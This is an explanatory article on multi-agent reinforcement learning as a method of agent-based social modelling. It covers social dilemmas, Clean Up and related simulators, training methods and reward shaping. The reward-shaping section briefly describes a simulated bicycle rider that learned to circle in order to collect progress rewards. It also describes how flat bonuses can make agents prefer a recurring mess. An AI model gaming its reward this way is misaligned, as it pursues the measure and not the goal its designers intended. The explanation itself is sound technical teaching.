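# Multi-agent reinforcement learning as agent-based modelling: rewarding events in a simulator and letting agents find the strategies

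## Agent-based models, games and learning agents

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Engineers use it for warehouse robots, self-driving cars and game-playing software. Since about 2017, some researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind, have also used it to model how groups of people behave. They write a small simulated world, decide which events in it earn a reward, put learning agents into it and observe what the agents learn to do. The method combines agent-based modelling, which comes from the social sciences, with game theory. It differs from earlier work in both fields in how much the modeller has to specify beforehand.

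### A model with its rules written by hand

An agent-based model is a computer model in which a social pattern results from many individual agents acting in a shared environment. The modeller describes the individuals and their surroundings, runs the program and looks at the population afterwards. Beyond this, the term is used loosely. In *Is the Juice Worth the Squeeze?*, Dahlke, Bogner and colleagues (2020) reviewed 397 journal publications on machine learning and agent-based models. They found no precise common definition of an agent-based model and thought one was unlikely to emerge.

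The standard example did not need a computer. The economist Thomas Schelling described it in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Models of Segregation* (1969), and then in an article, *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling scattered 138 counters at random over a board of 13 by 16 squares, half of one kind and half of the other, which left 70 squares empty. A counter was "content" if at least half of its neighbours in the eight surrounding squares were of its own kind. If it was not, Schelling moved it to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and he continued until every counter was content.

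At the start, 43 counters were discontented. The average share of neighbours of the same kind was 53% for one kind of counter and 46% for the other. By the end of one run, these shares had risen to about 83% and 80%. Changing the order of the moves changed the layout a good deal but had very little effect on its general character. Schelling estimated that anyone with a roll of pennies, a roll of nickels and a large sheet of paper could check this in about ten minutes.

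No counter's rule required a segregated board, and a perfectly alternating pattern would have satisfied them all. Hegselmann (2017), in *Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda*, says the model's main lesson is that massive segregation does not require a strong preference for it. Different attitudes can also produce much the same pattern, which matters as much to anyone trying to infer motives from it. Hegselmann traces an earlier checkerboard model to the 1949 dissertation of the psychologist James Sakoda. In the version Sakoda published in 1971, agents who disliked the other group and were indifferent to their own ended up in much the same clusters as agents with a different set of attitudes, though they got there by a different path.

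Schelling's model produced a surprising pattern in the population, but no individual counter could behave unexpectedly, because Schelling had specified when a counter moves and where it goes. A counter does not anticipate other counters' moves or try a different rule if the first one serves it badly. Dahlke and colleagues count this among the field's standing weaknesses, noting that in many agent-based models the agents are rather uniform and static, with little ability to learn or change their behaviour during a run.

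### Payoffs written in a table

Game theory starts from the payoffs of choices. Its simplest tool is the matrix game, a table that lists each player's payoff for every combination of choices. The best-known one is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the numbers from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). The first number in each cell is the payoff for the player who chooses the row.

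| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Four letters stand for the four payoffs that a player can get. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), T the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator (4), and S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Leibo and colleagues call a matrix game a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

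- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S, so that two cooperators do better together than a cooperator and a defector do.
- T > R or P > S, or both, so that there is some reason to defect.

The last condition covers two motives. If T > R, a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, which researchers call *greed*. If P > S, a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting too, which they call *fear*. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures these motives as the differences T − R and P − S, which both equal 1 in the table above. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. Chicken (3,3; 1,4; 4,1; 0,0, in the same order of cells) has greed without fear, since mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. Stag Hunt (4,4; 0,3; 3,0; 1,1) has fear without greed, since mutual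 cooperation gives each player the highest payoff and the only risk is that the other defects. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) still uses these conditions, but states them for each player separately to cover games in which the two players' payoffs differ.

The usual prediction for how players will behave in such a game is a Nash equilibrium, which is a joint strategy (one strategy for every player) from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection goes from 3 to 4. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium. A player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0, even though both players would get 3 if they switched together.

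Some games have several equilibria. Chicken has one in which the first player cooperates and the second defects, and another with the roles reversed. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With the payoffs given here, both games also have an equilibrium in which each player tosses a fair coin to choose an action. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. When there are several, the definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the players will reach.

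*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) lists good reasons why matrix games became popular in laboratories. A table captures the tension between individual and group compactly, and changing a few numbers turns one dilemma into another. Researchers in different countries can run the identical experiment, and game theory supplies an ideal strategy to compare with what people do.

The drawback is that the modeller must fill in every cell of the payoff table before anyone plays. Two players with two choices each require eight numbers, and the modeller must also decide beforehand what counts as cooperating, which can be the hard part. Hertz and colleagues point out that studies of long-lasting fisheries show that communities' rules for managing a catch mostly concern where, when and how people may fish, and less often how much. A table with the rows "cooperate" and "defect" cannot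 represent these details. Leibo and colleagues add that real cooperation takes time and comes in degrees, and that people usually see something of what the other is starting to do before they finish deciding.

### Strategies sent in by post

Repeating a matrix game restores some of the missing element of time, because a player can react to what the other did before. A strategy is then a whole plan, and the number of possible plans is enormous, but people still have to think of them. In the most famous study of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited academics and, later, readers of computer hobbyist magazines to submit strategies as computer programs. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random, with payoffs T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second had 63 strategies.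 Anatol Rapoport's Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies the opponent's previous move, won both.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving Fortran code of the 63 programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the repetitions. A more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of a cycle of mutual retaliation, won about 31%. When Knight and colleagues added newer strategies, they found that the original tournament had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat and that some little-known entries did well against more varied opponents. Tit for Tat's victory therefore depended partly on which strategies the entrants had thought of, and a strategy that none of them thought of could not affect the result.

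### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning replaces the entrant with a learning procedure. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) begins with a loop. At each step an agent receives an *observation*, what it can perceive of its surroundings, and chooses an *action*. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action from what it has observed, and often gives a probability for each action.

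Learning means changing the policy to get more reward. The agent isn't told which action is right, so it has to try things, including some that look unpromising, because an action with a poor immediate reward may lead to a situation where much better rewards are available. If the agent experiments too little, it gets stuck with the first passable habit, and if it experiments too much, it wastes time on actions it already has reason to think are bad.

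What the agent tries to maximise is the *discounted return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now. Albrecht and colleagues interpret γ in two equivalent ways, as how far-sighted the agent is or as the chance that the world continues after each step. On the second reading, 0.99 means a 1% chance of stopping after each step. In the rules for his second tournament, Axelrod announced a 0.00346 chance that a game would end after any move, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.99654.

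The choice of γ can change which policy is best. In one of the textbook's examples, a rover on Mars must get back to base. It can go straight down a steep slope, with an even chance of arriving (+10) or being destroyed (−10), or take a longer, safer route on which each leg carries a small penalty and a small risk of getting stuck. At γ = 0.95 the long route is worth 4.1 and the slope 0, so the long route is best. At γ = 0.5 the reward at the end of the long route is discounted so heavily that the slope is better.

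Discounting also matters for cooperation. If the Prisoner's Dilemma above is repeated without end against a Tit for Tat player, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − γ). Steady defection earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation does at least as well when γ is at least 1/3, and the same threshold applies against defecting every other round. Two Tit for Tat players are then in equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the single round. The payoffs of long-run strategies differ from those in the table and have to be calculated, which takes two lines of algebra in this game.

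When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's return depends on the policies of all the others. An agent's payoff is the discounted total reward it can expect under a given joint strategy, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium applies unchanged. Some researchers want to compute equilibria, and others want to build agents that perform well. Agent-based modellers have what Albrecht and colleagues call a descriptive agenda, which Leibo and colleagues express as the question "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" They therefore have to find out whether the agents reach an equilibrium at all.

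### Paying for events

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied cooperation in groups of people and of artificial agents in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*. They describe a multi-agent reinforcement learning model as an agent-based model with two parts: a simulator that researchers write and agents that learn inside it. In designing the simulator, "the modeler attaches rewards to physical events, not to joint strategies", where "physical" means physical in the simulated world. The following sections examine this claim.

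The approach builds on work that Leibo and colleagues published in 2017, and one of their games illustrates it. Two players move about a grid on which apples grow, and each receives a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while, but neither player receives a reward for this. This is a Markov game, which is played over many steps and in which actions affect both the rewards and the next state. The researchers specified the reward for an apple, but they had to run the game to learn the payoff to an aggressive player facing a peaceful one, which would be the entry T in a matrix game. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the designer of such a world need not understand the payoffs of its joint strategies in advance, and that the agents may discover strategies the designer did not know were possible.

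## How a simulator and learning agents are put together

The definition of a Markov game lists what the researchers have to supply and leaves open what the agents will do. Players usually see only part of the map, so the version in common use is the partially observable Markov game. As Hughes and colleagues define it, it consists of:

- N players.
- A set of states. A state is a complete description of the simulated world at one moment.
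- A set of actions for each player.
- An observation function, which turns the current state into what a given player perceives, as a list of numbers such as the colours of pixels.
- A transition function, which takes the state and all the players' actions and gives the probability of each possible next state.
- A reward function, which takes the state, all the actions and the next state and gives each player a number.

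"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. A repeated matrix game is a Markov game with a single state. With several states, as Albrecht and colleagues explain, each state has its own table of immediate rewards, and the players' actions help determine which table they face next. No single table therefore shows the payoff of a joint strategy.

Game theorists usually assume that the players know all these parts. Reinforcement learners typically start without knowing how the world changes, what the others earn or even what their own rewards are for. The researchers do not have to write out the transition probabilities either, because they need only a program that takes a state and a set of actions and produces one possible next state.

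### One step of Clean Up

Clean Up is one of the most heavily used of these worlds, and Hughes and colleagues cite a dozen earlier studies that ran it. Five players move about a grid of 23 by 16 squares with a river and an orchard some distance apart. A player receives a reward of 1 for each apple eaten. Pollution collects in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow back:

chance of regrowth = base rate × (H_depletion − F) / (H_depletion − H_abundance)

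F is the polluted fraction of the river. H_depletion is the fraction at which growth stops, and H_abundance is the fraction below which growth is at its maximum. For training, Hughes and colleagues set the base rate to 0.03, H_depletion to 0.32 and H_abundance to 0. With a clean river, an eaten apple has a 0.03 chance of growing back at each step, so it takes about 33 steps on average. At 16% pollution the chance falls to 0.015 and the average wait rises to about 67 steps, and at 32% no apples grow.

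At each step, a new unit of pollution also appears with probability 0.5, until the river reaches the 32% limit. The group has to remove one unit every two steps on average to keep pollution steady. Training episodes last 1,000 steps and begin with the river saturated and the orchard empty. No apples can grow until an agent has cleaned the river, so untrained agents can eat their first apples only after some of them have cleaned by chance.

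Suppose that in one step player 1 cleans away some pollution, player 2 walks onto an apple, player 3 fines player 2, player 4 turns left and player 5 stands still. Fining is carried over from earlier studies, and in training it takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. The simulator takes the five actions, removes the apple and the pollution, and draws random numbers for new pollution and new apples. It then gives each player a reward (0, −49, −1, 0 and 0, in order) and a new observation. Player 1 gets no reward for cleaning, although it makes apples grow faster for everyone.

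Players in *Clean Up* cooperate through a series of basic actions, not a single "cooperate" action. Implementations differ in detail, but the list in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) is typical: four movements, two turns, standing still, a penalty beam and a cleaning beam. The cleaning beam has no effect in the orchard, so to contribute, a player must walk to the river, aim and clean repeatedly, and it cannot eat while doing so. How much it contributes depends on how long it stays and how skilfully it aims. Whether these rules create a social dilemma depends on the game's numerical settings, and researchers check by running the game.

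### From pixels to movements

Each agent in the 2025 experiment is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its main input is an image of the area around the player. The first layers process the image, and a component with memory combines the result with information from earlier steps. The memory is useful because the current image may not show, for example, how dirty the river was when the player last saw it. The network outputs a probability for each action, which is the policy, and an estimate of the discounted reward still to come.

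The weights start out random, so the agent at first moves about aimlessly. Hughes and colleagues train it with a method called advantage actor-critic. The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the estimate of future reward. In its simplest form, the method computes an *advantage* after each action:

advantage = reward + γ × (estimate for the new situation) − (estimate for the old situation)

If the result is positive, the action turned out better than the critic's estimate, and the training program adjusts the weights to make that action more likely in similar situations. If the result is negative, the action becomes less likely. The program also moves the critic's estimates towards the rewards the agent receives.

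Suppose an agent is in the orchard and its critic estimates 10. It eats an apple for a reward of 1, and the new estimate is 9.5. With γ = 0.99, the advantage is 1 + 0.99 × 9.5 − 10, or about 0.4, so eating becomes more likely. Cleaning brings no reward, so from the same starting estimate its advantage is positive only if the new estimate is above about 10.1. For that, the critic must have learned that a cleaner river will bring *this* agent more apples. It may never learn that if the other players eat most of the apples.

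The full method uses longer stretches of experience, up to 100 steps at a time for the memory component. It also adds a small bonus for keeping action probabilities spread out, so the agent doesn't stop experimenting too early.

### A population of learners

Hughes and colleagues trained a population of 120 agents for each condition of their experiment and gave every agent its own network. Two thousand copies of Clean Up ran in parallel. For each episode in each copy, the program drew five agents at random, loaded their current weights and let them play. It then sent each agent's experience to a separate process that updated only that agent's network.

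Each agent learned from 100 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 episodes. This comes to about 2.4 million five-player episodes across the whole population. After training, the researchers froze the networks, divided the 120 agents at random into 24 groups of five and recorded seven episodes per group.

Drawing partners at random prevents an agent from fitting its policy to four particular companions, since a population of 120 contains nearly 8 million possible sets of four partners. Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020) found this problem of fitting to particular companions in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*. They put one learning agent among 300 rule-following agents in a game in which each player picks one of two options and wins by being in the minority. After training, the learner picked the winning side every time against those 300 agents but often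 failed against newly drawn populations of the same kind. When the researchers changed the population throughout training, the learner no longer relied on one opponent pattern. However, its memory of three rounds was too short for it to tell which population it was facing, and it still made mistakes.

### Separate learners, shared networks and central critics

The most direct way to train several agents is to treat them as one and learn a single policy that picks every agent's action. This is difficult because there are so many combinations. Five players with nine actions each have 9⁵ = 59,049 joint actions at every step. Researchers therefore mostly use one of three other arrangements.

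| Arrangement | What learns | Information used in training | Information used when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | One network per agent | The agent's own experience | The agent's own observations |
| Shared parameters | One network for all agents | Everyone's experience, pooled | The agent's own observations |
| Central critic | Policies, plus a critic with a wider view | All agents' observations or the whole state | The agent's own observations |

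Agents that share parameters can still behave differently at a given moment because they stand in different places and see different things. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that shared and separate networks had nearly identical learning curves, and that shared networks took slightly less time to train. They also note that separate networks preserve differences between agents and keep the group from settling on uniform conventions. In a model of society, preserving these differences matters more than a small saving in training time. Hertz and colleagues warn that sharing weights can change how one should interpret the results.

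A central critic helps an agent judge its actions, using information the agent lacks. Osoba and colleagues gave their agents one during training and took it away afterwards. In Guo and colleagues' tests, a method of this type did well in Clean Up but learned less steadily, and in two other worlds it did worse than independent learners who all received the group's total reward. A central critic is harder to defend as a model of people learning from their own lives, since nobody can see everything that everyone else sees. Hughes and colleagues used fully independent learning.

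### Why the world keeps changing

Independent learning has a well-known difficulty. An agent treats the other players as part of its environment, but they are learning too, so the environment changes as they do. Researchers call such an environment *non-stationary*. Albrecht and colleagues write the world as agent i experiences it roughly as follows:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

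The left side is the chance of arriving in state s′ when agent i takes action aᵢ in state s. The sum on the right runs over every combination a₋ᵢ of the other agents' actions. Each term is the simulator's fixed transition probability T times the probability that the others' policies πⱼ, which can change, produce that combination.

Suppose the river stays usable if at least one of two other players cleans, and each independently cleans with probability 0.5. An agent that stays in the orchard then finds a usable river 75% of the time. If training lowers each probability to 0.1, the figure falls to 19%, even though the simulator's rules haven't changed. The agent's earlier estimate of the value of staying in the orchard is now wrong. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call this the moving-target problem, because the best policy changes as the other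 agents' policies change.

As a result, the usual mathematical guarantees for a single learner no longer hold. According to Albrecht and colleagues, the known guarantees for several learners cover only restricted kinds of game, and some apply only to two players with two actions each. They report that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an idealised version of one independent learning method can fluctuate chaotically and never settle, but its average rewards are higher than those of mutual defection, the game's only equilibrium.

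Early experience can also determine which of several equilibria the agents reach. In the textbook's version of Stag Hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, and two who both hunt hare get 2 each. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Against a partner who is still acting at random, hunting stag brings 2 on average and hunting hare brings 2.5. Both agents therefore start to favour hare, which makes stag an even worse choice, and they can end up in the poorer equilibrium. An engineer would regard this as a failure of the learning method, but it may be a finding for someone modelling a society if people's early experience resembles the agents'.

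Even so, independent learners often work well in practice. Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison in which these learners were often competitive with more elaborate methods.

### Two sets of controls

Hertz and colleagues divide the researcher's choices into those about the environment and those about the agent. The environment choices include the map, where and how quickly resources grow, what players can see and which actions they have. The agent choices include how much it remembers, what information it receives and what it finds rewarding. In one study they describe, agents with more working memory learned less discriminatory ways of choosing partners because they were better at ignoring features that merely correlated with being a good partner.

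The SocialJax experiments varied both. Besides Clean Up, they include Commons Harvest, in which apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back once players strip a patch bare. One map is open, and another has two rooms, each with a single entrance that a player can defend. On every map, Guo and colleagues also changed how much agents valued each other's rewards by making them hand over part of what they earned. The columns below show how much another player's reward counts compared with the agent's own, and the cells give the mean return.

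| World | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, two rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |

In Clean Up, agents that cared only about their own apples ended up with none, while those with a little concern for others did far better. More concern did not always help. Guo and colleagues suggest that when everyone receives the same reward, an agent can't easily tell which of its actions earned it and can benefit from the others' work without contributing. Results for the middle columns varied a good deal between training runs, so their exact order is uncertain, but they were clearly above zero. In Commons Harvest, walls made almost no difference to wholly selfish agents, but with a weight of ¼, agents in the two rooms earned more than twice as much as those on the open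 map. The effect of the walls therefore depended on the weight, which an experiment varying only the map or only the agents would not have shown.

The controls on the agent can also reintroduce assumptions that the simulator leaves out. Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a running record of how much players had recently cleaned, together with a reward term for reputation. The simulator does not define cooperation, but this record specifies for the agents which behaviour counts as a contribution.

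### The tools in use

Melting Pot, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2021 and extended in 2022, has been the main collection of such worlds for several years. It provides many games and a standard test of how trained agents perform with partners they have never met. Its second version contains Clean Up, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses to study fairness. Guo and colleagues say that training agents on Melting Pot takes either more than 1,000 processors or a great deal of time, and that the code for its original baseline agents is not public.

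SocialJax rebuilds nine of these worlds so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics chip. A single copy of Clean Up is slower than the original, at about 1,100 steps per second against 2,700, but 4,096 copies together reach about 610,000. Guo and colleagues estimate that training in Clean Up is 50 to 140 times faster overall. The rebuild also changed some of the games. SocialJax agents receive a grid of numbers instead of an image, seven of them play Clean Up by default, and the river stays clean for the first 50 steps. Two studies of "Clean Up" may therefore have used noticeably different games, and their scores are not directly comparable.

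Newer tools use the separation between simulator and agent. A simulator needs only an action from each player, which can come from a neural network, a person at a keyboard or a program. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a language model writes the policy for Clean Up as code. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) adds mixed-interest worlds with reference strategies from game theory. It uses the programming interface of PettingZoo, a widely used library of multi-agent games, so existing training software can connect to it.

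*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these tools, which hides some of the rules. In its version of Clean Up, players must discover which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste, and there are more than 57 million possible sets of rules. The players are language models in teams of five. Their weights do not change during play, and they learn by keeping notes over five attempts at the same map. Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the eight models tested. Discovering the rules often raised a team's score, but fewer and fewer players did the cleaning. In the tool's version of Commons Harvest, every team eventually ate the last apple.

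## Why the designer need not know what joint strategies pay

A modeller can reward events and ignore joint strategies for three reasons. The reward rule covers one step of the simulation at a time. The payoff of a joint strategy follows from that rule, the way the world changes and the players' policies together. A learning agent needs only the rewards it receives, not a table of payoffs. Nobody therefore has to write the table, but it is easy to read more into this conclusion than these reasons support.

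### From single rewards to payoffs

The apple reward in Clean Up is a one-line rule that adds 1 if a player has just stepped onto an apple. The rule doesn't refer to strategies, so a player that has cleaned for 200 steps gets the same reward for an apple as one that has never visited the river.

The payoff to player i of a joint strategy π is the expected discounted sum of such rewards:

V_i(π) = E[ r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + … ]

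Here r_i(t) is player i's reward at step t, and E stands for the average over everything random, both in the simulator and in the players' choices. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out a case small enough to do by hand. The world has two states, A and B, and switches between them at every step, whatever the players do. Two players follow fixed policies, under which player 1 loses 0.3 on average in state A and gains 1.75 in state B. With γ = 0.9, player 1's payoffs from each starting state satisfy two equations:

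V(A) = −0.3 + 0.9 × V(B)

V(B) = 1.75 + 0.9 × V(A)

The solution is about 6.71 from state A and 7.79 from state B. Neither number appears in the reward rule, and both also depend on how the state changes and which policies the players use. If the world stayed in its starting state, the same rewards and policies would give −3 from A and 17.5 from B. If player 2 switched to its best policy, player 1 could get at most 4.74 from state A, whatever policy it used.

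A modeller who changes the map or the growth rate of apples therefore changes the payoffs of joint strategies without changing the reward rule. This example had two states, so working out the new payoffs took two equations. In Clean Up, a state includes what is on every square, so there are too many states for anyone to write out the equations.

The learner does not need the payoffs of joint strategies, because the advantage formula in the previous section uses only the reward the agent has just received and the agent's own two estimates.

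A table of the payoffs for every joint strategy would be too large to write down. The agents that Leibo and colleagues trained had eight actions and played for 1,000 steps. The simplest kind of strategy is a fixed list of 1,000 actions, carried out regardless of what the player sees. There are 8¹⁰⁰⁰ such lists, or about 10⁹⁰³, so a table for two players would need about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ cells, one for each pair of lists. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If each player could also react to a single yes-or-no observation at every step, the number of strategies per player would rise to about 10¹⁸⁰⁶, and real policies react to whole images. The 120 agents in the Clean Up experiment learned from about 2.4 million episodes, a negligible fraction of the possibilities. This was enough because a neural network applies what it has learned in one situation to similar ones, and because training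 looks for improvements instead of trying every alternative.

The designer sets the payoff of every joint strategy by writing the simulator, without calculating any of them. Similarly, the rules of chess define checkmate, but whoever wrote them didn't need to know how good each opening was. Hertz and colleagues describe the difference between setting payoffs and knowing them with a distinction by the statistician L. J. Savage. In a "small world", people can work out the consequences of their choices before acting, while in a "large world" they sometimes have to deal with them as they arise. Modelling a fishery as a simple matrix game assumes that the fishery is a small world.

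### One reward rule, three games

An invented example shows how a payoff can change sign while the reward rule stays the same. Two players gather apples for 30 steps and receive a reward of 1 for each apple. The world produces s apples per step, and ungathered apples do not carry over. Each player can gather at most 0.2 apples per step, and if there are too few for both, they share equally. A player can also remove its rival for 25 steps, but must first spend 5 steps attacking, during which it gathers nothing. Neither player receives a reward for the attack itself.

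With a supply of s = 0.2, two peaceful players get 0.1 apples each per step. An attacker gives up 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 apples, then gathers 0.2 per step instead of 0.1 for 25 steps, a gain of 2.5, so attacking a peaceful rival is worthwhile. With s = 0.4, both players already gather as much as they can, so an attacker gives up 5 × 0.2 = 1 apple and cannot use the apples its rival leaves behind. Between these two supplies, an attacker gains 25 × (0.2 − s/2) apples and gives up 5 × s/2, and the two amounts are equal at s = 1/3.

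Filling in the rest of the table requires one more rule, for the case in which both players attack. Suppose that a coin toss decides which of them succeeds. Total apples over the 30 steps are then:

| Supply per step | Both peaceful (R) | Attacker of a peaceful player (T) | Peaceful player under attack (S) | Both attack, on average (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
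| 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |

At a supply of 0.3, the table meets every condition for a social dilemma and is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At 0.4, a player facing a peaceful opponent gets 6 by staying peaceful and 5 by attacking, so fear is the only remaining motive to attack and the game is a Stag Hunt. At 0.2, both greed and fear are present, but attacking a peaceful player only moves apples from one player to the other. 2R therefore equals T + S, and the game narrowly fails the condition that two cooperators must do better together than a cooperator and a defector. A designer who set the reward at "1 per apple" and changed the supply would have produced three different games.

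The weight agents give to future reward also matters, because an attacker gives up reward first and gains it later. At a supply of 0.2, attacking a peaceful rival increases an agent's discounted return only if γ is above about 0.87. Leibo and colleagues observed an effect in the same direction in their apple-gathering game, where more far-sighted agents attacked more readily.

The example is simple enough for the designer to calculate the reward from each joint strategy. If the apples grow in patches and the rival can dodge, that calculation becomes impractical, but the reward rule is still one line.

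### When the reward describes the strategy

The designer still chooses which events to reward, and this choice can build in the strategy that the agents are supposed to find. Suppose a designer wanted agents in Clean Up to clean, and gave them a reward of 1 for each piece of pollution they removed. This would still reward an event in a single step, as the argument requires. But if the agents then cleaned the river, they would only be doing what the designer had directly rewarded.

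Engineers do this on purpose and call it *reward shaping*. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014) gives the example of a football game in which a player gets credit only after a goal. Learning is slow because a long series of actions comes before each reward, and it is hard to tell which of them helped. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, but they can also backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for making progress. The program learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly.

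Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe for a single agent. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this reward whenever the world moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Such rewards never change which policies are best. Apart from rescaling all the rewards, any other change may make the agent learn a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The proof depends on a cancellation. Written out over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards are

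[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. (If the run ends, the final state must have potential 0.)

Suppose a clean river has potential 10, a dirty one has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Cleaning a dirty river earns the agent 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If the river is dirty again one step later, the agent loses 10, which is 9 after discounting, so it has gained nothing. If the river stays clean, the agent loses 1 at every later step, and these losses also add up to 9 after discounting. If each cleaning instead earned a flat bonus of 9, an agent that cleaned the river every second step, with the dirt returning in between, would collect about 47 after discounting, and would have a reason to prefer a river that keeps getting dirty.

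With several players, shaping of this form also leaves the Nash equilibria of the game unchanged, as Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* and Lu and colleagues proved separately. Each player may have its own potential function. From a given starting state, shaping shifts a player's payoff by the same amount whatever the joint strategy, so it does not change what that player gains by switching strategy. Lu and colleagues also proved a converse: if the extra rewards do not have this form, there may be a game whose equilibria they change.

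This guarantee is weaker than it looks for someone modelling a society, because it covers the set of equilibria but not which one the agents reach. In a game with several equilibria, that may be what the modeller most needs to know. *SAT-MARL* (2020) notes that potential-based shaping can raise or lower performance, depending on the scenario. The guarantee also requires shaping and learning to use the same γ. The experiments in that paper mostly used 1.0 for one and 0.95 for the other, though the effect was negligible in the case tested. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* describes shaping as a way to build in knowledge of good strategies. In its experiments with KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, shaping encouraged players to keep their distance from teammates or take on particular roles. In theory this changes only how the players explore, but the designer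 is still directing that exploration.

Other kinds of shaping can change the game itself. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that arbitrary rewards for particular agents may encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions. Sometimes the change is deliberate. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents act on behalf of people and, left to themselves, tend towards the equilibrium that is worse for the group. They find the best equilibrium more often when they receive a bonus that depends partly on whether they have cooperated. This is a sensible way to build useful agents, but a designer who rewards cooperation has to define it beforehand, and so gives up the advantage claimed in the argument.

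The best reply is to reward only ends, not the means to them. The basic version of Clean Up does this by rewarding apples but not cleaning. The reputation term that Hughes and colleagues added to their agents does not, because it depends on how much each player cleans, and they note that such terms are mathematically equivalent to shaping. A designer can still write a reward rule without knowing the payoffs of joint strategies, but readers have to check for each model whether the rule favours one of those strategies.

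### Events that involve several players

Some rewarded events are defined partly by joint behaviour. In Wolfpack, a hunting game by Leibo and colleagues, every wolf within a certain distance of the prey gets a reward for a capture, and the reward is larger if both wolves are there.

The distinction between rewarding events and specifying payoffs disappears in the extreme case of a repeated matrix game, where the reward rule is the payoff table. "Player 1 defected while player 2 cooperated" is an event in a single step, and the table lists its reward. Mathematically, a designer can write a social dilemma directly into a simulator and call the table's cells events.

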